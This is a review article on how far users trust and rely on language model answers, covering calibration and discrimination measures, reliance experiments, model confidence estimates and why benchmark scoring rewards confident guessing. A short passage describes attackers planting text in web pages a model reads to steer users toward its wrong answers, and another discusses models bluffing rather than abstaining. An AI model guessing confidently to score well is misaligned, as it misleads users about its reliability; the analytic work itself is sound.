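# User trust in language model answers: how well it matches reliability, and how adversarial inputs exploit it

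## Terms and measures of trust, reliance and reliability

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT on these models, and people ask the chatbots about homework, symptoms, law and code. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to read like the right ones. Researchers who study user trust examine how far people believe the answers, what they do with them, and how closely both match the model's reliability, which means how often its answers are correct on a stated kind of question. Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from studies of pilots and plant operators working with automatic controls, and from experiments on how people take advice. A second body of research, closer to computer security, deals with people who deliberately make models fail.

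A wrong answer passes through several stages before it does any damage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice question whose correct option is A. The model gives option C the highest probability, 0.46, so it answers C. That probability is the model confidence, which the reader never sees. She sees a paragraph explaining why the answer is C, and whatever certainty it expresses, in words or numbers, is the stated confidence. After reading it, she puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, which is the reader's confidence. She then decides whether to write down C, look it up or pick something else. The last stage is feedback, which she may not get. A student gets a marked paper back, but someone settling an argument over dinner probably never finds out whether the answer was right.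 *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. It found that 14% were unsure whether they had ever met such an error, and 49% said that errors had left their trust unchanged.

In the invented case, the model's own confidence estimate was a reasonable warning that the answer might be wrong, but the answer's wording did not convey it. Other failures happen at a different stage, for instance when a reader doubts a wrong answer but uses it anyway because she is in a hurry. The stages therefore need separate names and measurements.

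### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines is *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers Lee and See. It starts from accidents in which people trusted machines too much. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. The paper also describes people who trusted machines too little, such as paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

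Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is behaviour. They connect the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still judges that following the advice is the best option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) states that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived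 risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings on a scale of trust and intention to rely and their tendency to follow the AI's advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes them a poor substitute for observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Survey results on trust in chatbots are therefore weak evidence about how often people act on wrong answers.

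Lee and See's most influential idea is that trust should match capability. They call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust (Ryser and colleagues prefer "undertrust" for language models). Lee and See also define the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If resolution is poor, a person trusts a very good system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If someone trusts a chatbot to fix grammar but checks every legal citation it produces, their trust has high functional specificity.

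This last property is harder to achieve with a chatbot than with an autopilot, which has a short list of modes. A language model accepts any question, and its capability varies from one question to the next with no indication to the user.

### Overreliance and underreliance

For a single answer, the possibilities fit in a small table.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person follows the answer** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
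| **Person does not follow it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Public discussion concentrates on the top right cell, but relying less on a model can make decisions less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with a model that is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions. A person who follows every recommendation is correct 70% of the time, while one who overrides every recommendation commits no overreliance but is correct only 30% of the time.

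Milder caution can fail too. Suppose a reader rejects 40 of 100 such answers at random. She now follows 18 wrong answers instead of 30, but she also rejects 28 right ones, so her total falls from 70 correct to 54. The amount of reliance alone determines very little about final accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that when an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it 66.7% of the time, final accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person overrides.

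These calculations assume two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer produces a right one. Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the replacement may also be wrong. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time. They were laypeople facing specialist questions, and an expert might do better. Still, rejecting an answer improves accuracy only if the replacement is more likely to be right. Schemmer and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where nobody can detect an AI's errors, a person who cares only about accuracy should always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse.

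### Measuring confidence: calibration and discrimination

Improvement therefore depends on telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can ask readers for the probability that each answer is right, then score these estimates in two ways.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the numbers are honest on average. The researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

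$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{conf}$ and $\text{acc}$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. A value of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. Because the formula takes absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

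The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \Bigl[\, I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(C_i = C_j) \Bigr]$$

Here $i$ indexes the $N_{+}$ right answers and $j$ the $N_{-}$ wrong ones, $C$ is the confidence, and $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

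Suppose Reader A rates 100 answers, 70 of them right, and gives each a confidence of 0.9. All 100 fall in one bin, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so the calibration error is 0.20. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUC is 0.5.

Reader B gives a confidence of 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Her confidence equals the accuracy in both groups (54/60 = 0.9 and 16/40 = 0.4), so her calibration error is 0. The AUC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the two are tied in 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (1,296 + 708/2)/2,100, or about 0.79.

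The treatment of ties can change scores considerably. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the half credit for ties, which would give Reader A a score of 0 and Reader B about 0.62.

A reader can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If she gave 0.7 to every answer, her calibration error would be 0 but her AUC would be 0.5, and her ratings wouldn't help her decide which answers to check. If Reader B had said 0.99 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.4, her AUC would still be 0.79, but her calibration error would rise to about 0.25. Poor calibration looks easier to fix than poor discrimination, because telling Reader A that the model is right 70% of the time would correct her calibration, while better discrimination requires information about the individual answer.

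Calibration error also needs a lot of data. With 40 questions per participant, Steyvers and colleagues computed the AUC for each person but had to pool participants to compute the calibration error. Pooling can hide miscalibration, because one person's overconfidence cancels another's underconfidence in the same bin. Readers' confidence scored worse than the models' own confidence on both measures.

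### The judge-advisor experiment

Confidence ratings record what a reader believes. To measure reliance, experimenters have to observe decisions. But if a person's final answer matches the model's, she may have followed the model or thought the same all along.

The usual remedy comes from research on human advice. A "judge" answers a question alone, sees the answer of an "advisor", and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues applied this design to AI advice and drew two ratios from it, keeping only cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

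- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

These measures exclude cases where the person initially agreed with the AI, because it is impossible to tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also describes this limit.

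In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a text classifier, a simpler kind of AI than a language model. Among the 100 participants who saw the classifier's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. This means that participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% (100 minus 71.9). Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

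Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide the rate of switching to helpful advice by the rate of switching to harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people switch to helpful and harmful advice at the same rate. Schemmer's control group would have a ratio of about 1.05.

Bo and colleagues studied reliance on the language model GPT-4o using reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and photographs of jars, in which participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. For the jars, they measured weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. Participants relied on the model in 79.7% of trials if any weight above 0.01 counts as reliance, but in 32.7% if only near-total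 adoption (above 0.99) counts. Both figures come from the same answers, so a reliance rate means little unless the threshold is also reported.

### Competing measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies into three groups. Ten use only the advice and the final decision, as in the table above, ten use Schemmer's ratios, and two assess whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The groups use conflicting labels for the same behavior. A person who starts out wrong and then adopts correct advice shows appropriate reliance in the first group's terms, correct AI reliance in the second's, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third's.

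*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria for excessive reliance. Under the first, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right. Under the second, it is excessive if they accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. Under the third, it is excessive if people who would have been right alone accept wrong suggestions more often than people who would have been wrong alone accept right ones. If Reader A follows all 100 answers, her reliance is excessive under the first criterion, because her 100% acceptance rate exceeds the system's 70% accuracy. It is not excessive under the second, because she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

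Overall scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

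Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in published results. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should rely on it more. Yet when researchers count errors case by case, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should rely on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that the problem is the standard "follow it when right, reject it when wrong", which judges people by the outcome when they could only act on the evidence they had.

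Their alternative defines the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. The benchmark is what a perfectly rational person could have achieved with the same information. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the reader's first answer differs from the model's on all 100 two-option questions, and the model is right on 70. Siding with the model every time gives 70 correct, the best anyone can do without looking at individual questions. Now suppose the available cues let the reader sort the model's answers no more finely than Reader B did, into 60 with 54 right and 40 with 16 right. The best strategy is then to follow the model on the 60 and keep one's own answer on the 40, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 correct.

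Reader A follows every answer and scores 70. That is the best possible score for anyone who follows every answer, so her whole shortfall of 8 is what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, meaning that she relies too much. The reader who turned down 40 answers at random scores 54. Her reliance level is exactly right at 60%, so her whole shortfall of 24 is discrimination loss, meaning that she follows the wrong 60 answers. Telling her to be more or less careful would not address this problem. If Reader B acts on her ratings, she still commits 6 acts of overreliance and 16 of underreliance by the table's count, although no one with the same cues could have done better.

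This seems to be the sounder way to think about reliance, but it requires each person's first answer, a payoff for every outcome and an estimate of what the cues were worth. The table is still useful for describing what happened, though not every entry in the overreliance cell reflects a lapse of judgement.

### What advice that is wrong by design cannot show

Most of these experiments need plenty of wrong advice, so experimenters arrange for it. Schemmer's classifier was 86% accurate, but the reviews were selected so that it was wrong on half of them. Bo and colleagues prepared both right and wrong advice from GPT-4o for each law school question and showed the two equally often. This design is good for one purpose, which is comparing how people respond to right and wrong advice. Because chance decides who sees which, any difference in how often people follow the two must come from the advice.

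The share of wrong answers that people follow does not show how often reliance goes wrong in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the answers are wrong. In the study by Bo and colleagues, participants answered 36.0% of the law school questions correctly alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the advice had it. Bo and colleagues warn that these figures do not represent real performance with GPT-4o. If people follow 60% of the wrong answers they see, they make 30 bad decisions per 100 answers when half the answers are wrong, and 3 per 100 when one in twenty is. This calculation assumes that the 60% stays the same as the error rate changes, and it may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too heavily on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones.

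Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A model's own mistakes presumably cluster on certain kinds of question, and an experienced user might have learned which. When a study randomly gives some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same question, the kind of question no longer helps them spot errors.

Schoeffer and colleagues object to requiring participants to answer before they see the advice, because many real decisions include no independent human attempt and people may cling to their first answer. Bo and colleagues reply that paid participants who see the advice straight away have little reason to engage with the question, which can inflate overreliance. Both objections are fair, but they favour opposite designs, so results from the two are best kept separate.

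The method is even harder to apply to conversations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, ask what to record when a user accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation. They propose judging reliance by whether the user reached the desired outcome. This suits open-ended tasks, but makes it hard to distinguish careless decisions from unlucky ones.

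### Reliability when someone else picks the question

All of these measures take the questions as given. An adversarial input is text or other input that a person or program has built or chosen to make a model fail. Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail.

Both matter for trust because reliability is an average over some set of questions, and an attacker does not have to draw from that set. The model in the running example is right on 70 answers out of 100. Someone who knows which 30 it gets wrong can arrange for a user to see only those. The user may not have to type anything unusual, since the attacker's text may be in a web page that the model reads. Reader B's confidence of 0.9 matched the model's accuracy on the full set, where 54 of the 60 answers she rated 0.9 were right. On the attacker's selection, she would still give 0.9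 to six answers, and all six would be wrong.

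## How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Readers who want to sort right answers from wrong ones need a cue about each answer, which the model itself might provide. Researchers have four common ways to measure a model's confidence as a number, like the 0.46 in the example from Steyvers and colleagues. These methods can give quite different results for the same model.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence estimate

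A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can stop the model just before it writes the letter of its answer and compare the probabilities of the letters. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, divide the probability $P_k$ of each letter by the total for all four, because some probability always goes to tokens that are not options:

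$$p_k = \frac{P_k}{P_A + P_B + P_C + P_D}$$

If the letters have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5.

Measuring a model's confidence from its token probabilities requires access to those probabilities, which companies often withhold for their commercial models. It also requires a list of answer options, because in free text "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them. Researchers can instead average the token probabilities across a written answer, but Terranova and colleagues argue that this average reflects how fluent the text is more than how likely the answer is to be right.

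Another method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question. They then showed it the question and its answer with the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it gave to "True". This works for free text and computer code, but it still requires token probabilities. In 2022 it also required solved examples in the prompt. Without them, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. The method worked better when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them, especially for short answers. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible.

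Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When the model was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a story-completion task. Training on more tasks, including story completion, raised the story-completion AUC to 0.853. A confidence estimate that works on one kind of question may therefore be little better than chance on another.

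Researchers without access to token probabilities can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly, since models choose tokens partly at random and the answers can differ. Terranova and colleagues drew ten answers per question and used the share of the most common one as the confidence, so seven Bs out of ten gave 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and with free text, another model usually has to judge whether two answers agree. The more basic weakness is that consistent answers can be wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it all ten times and score 1.0.

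Finally, a user can ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This takes one prompt and is the only one of the four that an ordinary reader is likely to see. But the model writes the number like any other text, so it need not match the underlying probabilities. Models in the study by Terranova and colleagues favoured multiples of five. They sometimes gave less than 25% to the option they had chosen out of four, which is incoherent because the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. Before scoring phrases, the researchers had to convert them into probabilities, using ranges that native speakers assigned to a sample of hedges.

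Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence (token probabilities, repeated samples, hedging phrases and stated numbers) in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated samples, phrases and numbers. Asking for a hedge made the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter and 0.28 when it gave a hedged answer after seeing examples. In a smaller test with free-text answers, phrases did better than average token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.490 and 0.537 respectively.

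### Early results and the effect of later training

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question-answering tasks and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated, provided that the questions came with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, and it remained good on TruthfulQA, a somewhat adversarial set of questions.

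The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options is apparently easier than recognising that all of them are wrong.

Most of these results came from base models, which have learned only to predict text. Companies train a base model further before the public uses it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues tested one model after such training and found it badly miscalibrated. Dividing all its scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this by pulling extreme values towards the middle. On a two-option question, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.86. The same divisor worked on three different sets of questions. With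 two options, dividing every score by the same number cannot change which of two answers has the higher confidence, so this fix does not change discrimination.

In 2023, OpenAI published charts showing the same pattern for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. Terranova and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. When they measured confidence from token probabilities or repeated samples, the extra training generally made calibration worse but discrimination better. When they used the model's stated confidence, the training improved calibration. Later training therefore often distorts the scale of a model's confidence without destroying the information about which answers are likely to be right. Researchers can correct the distortion if they have the token probabilities, but readers have no way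 to do so.

### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers an explanation for why models so confidently state plausible falsehoods, which it calls hallucinations. The paper makes one argument about base models and another about what happens after pretraining.

The argument about base models compares writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Suppose a test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then

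$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of plausible valid and plausible false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and training on text prediction pushes it towards zero.

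If the training text never mentions a person, the model has no pattern from which to learn their birthday. It can do little better than chance at telling the true date from the 364 false ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half. Because the ratio of valid to false statements is also tiny, the bound is close to 1, and nearly every such date the model produces will be false. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these cases are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about that share, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

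A well-calibrated model can still mislead users. For example, a model that gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong, and the reader doesn't see the probability.

A chatbot could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and developers do train models to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth could rank "I don't know" below an answer containing a falsehood. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing.

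Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what happens to a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% | Best choice |
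| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3.)

### Results for recent models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

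The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty. The remaining questions are abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

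For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most readers would probably accept losing those right answers to avoid the wrong ones, but the safeguard lowered the accuracy scores of all four models. When the question included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

The experiment also measured overconfidence. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

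In April 2026, the website Live in the Future reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate looks worse than any of the figures above, but it makes sense as a share of the questions the model failed to get right, not of all questions, since at most 43% of its answers were wrong. This implies roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 abstentions per 100 questions.

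Gemini 3 Pro's rate, calculated the same way from the table, is about 97% and Claude Opus 4.5's is about 48%, although Gemini gave slightly fewer wrong answers overall. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, and is a poor guide to how often a reader will meet a wrong answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests.

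### Objections to the scoring argument

The evidence that leaderboards cause bluffing is indirect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the argument, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores would penalize a developer who adopted the safeguard, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. Some developers seem willing to accept lower accuracy scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when nothing in the prompt rewarded abstaining.

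*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse and increases wrong answers in other subject areas. This is more direct support because the scoring rule is part of the training, so its effect does not depend on what developers want from a leaderboard.

The remedy also assumes that the model's confidence is roughly correct. If a model is right 60% of the time but its internal estimate is 90%, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. The negative scores in the *Nature* experiment suggest that this happens. Stating the penalty reveals overconfidence, but developers still have to remove it through training.

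Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A model might learn to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty but keep guessing in conversation. They also note that scoring answers as right, wrong or abstained leaves out hedged answers. This scoring also ignores how serious an error is, though a wrong elevator capacity can do much more harm than a wrong acronym.

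Invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, are another difficult case for the theory. Its best-known part, the argument about facts that appear once in the training data, does not explain them, because books and articles tend to appear many times and should therefore produce few errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are simply worse than databases at storing titles, which is plausible.

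### Whether hedging words track confidence

Most readers see confidence expressed in words such as "probably" or "I think" rather than in numbers, and people interpret these words differently. A model might still use them in its own consistent way, for example by writing "perhaps" only when its confidence is near 0.8. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency.

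In one study, researchers told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For every sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They used the average share across all sentences containing "I think" as the measure of the model's confidence when it uses that phrase. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

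Within a single dataset, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with errors of 0.08 to 0.16. When averages from one dataset were applied to another, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same phrase may therefore signal different levels of confidence on trivia and science questions, and readers have no way to tell when it does.

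The hedges also differed little from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean, with the lowest percentages for two Gemini 3 models. Liu and Cohan take this as evidence that models fail to differentiate their hedges, noting that sentence-level confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1. But nearly all the sentences could still have had confidence near 1, in which case there would be little difference for the hedges to express.

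In Liu and Cohan's results, the ranking of hedges by confidence looked stable across datasets, with a correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they removed the sentences without hedges, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39, although one small model showed no drop. For most models, then, whether the model hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses.

These models may be poor judges of their own confidence, or they may be bad at putting a probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the second problem by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models sets of simulated predictions on subjects such as floods, cancer and gambling, and asked them to choose among seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same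 input, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the exact summary figures did not solve the problem, so at least part of the failure is in putting the figures into words. Most of the nine models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

Calibration also varies by language. In the comparison by Terranova and colleagues, it was significantly better in English than in German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, but not significantly better than in French. Lower accuracy in the other languages did not fully explain the gap. The study covered only widely used languages with plenty of training text.

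### Training models to express confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a way to train models to state accurate confidence. The model writes a confidence number after its answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6, and about 0.36 if it states 0.95. The expected penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

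Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, pursue a different target. They train a model to give each sentence a confidence number that matches its agreement across repeated samples. The model also estimates what share of its numbers match. Among answers that already match better than average, training gives extra weight to those for which this estimate is accurate. The multiplier is $1 + Z$, where

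$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

and $F_{\text{pred}}$ and $F_{\text{gold}}$ are the estimated and actual shares. If 80% of the numbers match and the model estimates 50%, the multiplier is 1.91. A perfect estimate would make it 2.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, using a score on which 1 means a perfect match between stated confidence and agreement. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3 8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Similar reinforcement learning without the extra weighting produced scores of 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Much larger models scored lower than the trained models even with special prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70 and GPT-5 at 0.61. When a second model turned the numbers into hedges, the trained models' scores stayed at 0.82 and 0.83, so their confidence can still match agreement when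 expressed in words.

However, this score compares a model's stated confidence with its own consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score for how well that consistency predicted correctness, where lower is better. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.31 to 0.19. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.33 to 0.26, but ordinary reinforcement learning brought it to 0.20. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. The retrained Llama model reported its internal confidence quite faithfully, but that confidence predicted correctness slightly worse than a constant 50% would.

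## How readers judge whether an answer is right

A model's confidence helps a reader only if the text conveys it, and Steyvers and colleagues measured how well written answers do this. Their 301 participants, all in the United States, read questions with a model's written answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, but the models in it date from 2022 to 2024.

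### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Some groups saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini. The researchers measured the models' confidence using the letter probabilities for multiple choice and the true-or-false method for trivia.

The explanations came from a separate prompt, which included the model's answer and a request to explain it. This kind of prompt encourages the model to defend its answer even when its confidence is low. In the first experiment, 122 participants read these default explanations.

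| Source of answers | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs, where 0.5 means chance performance.

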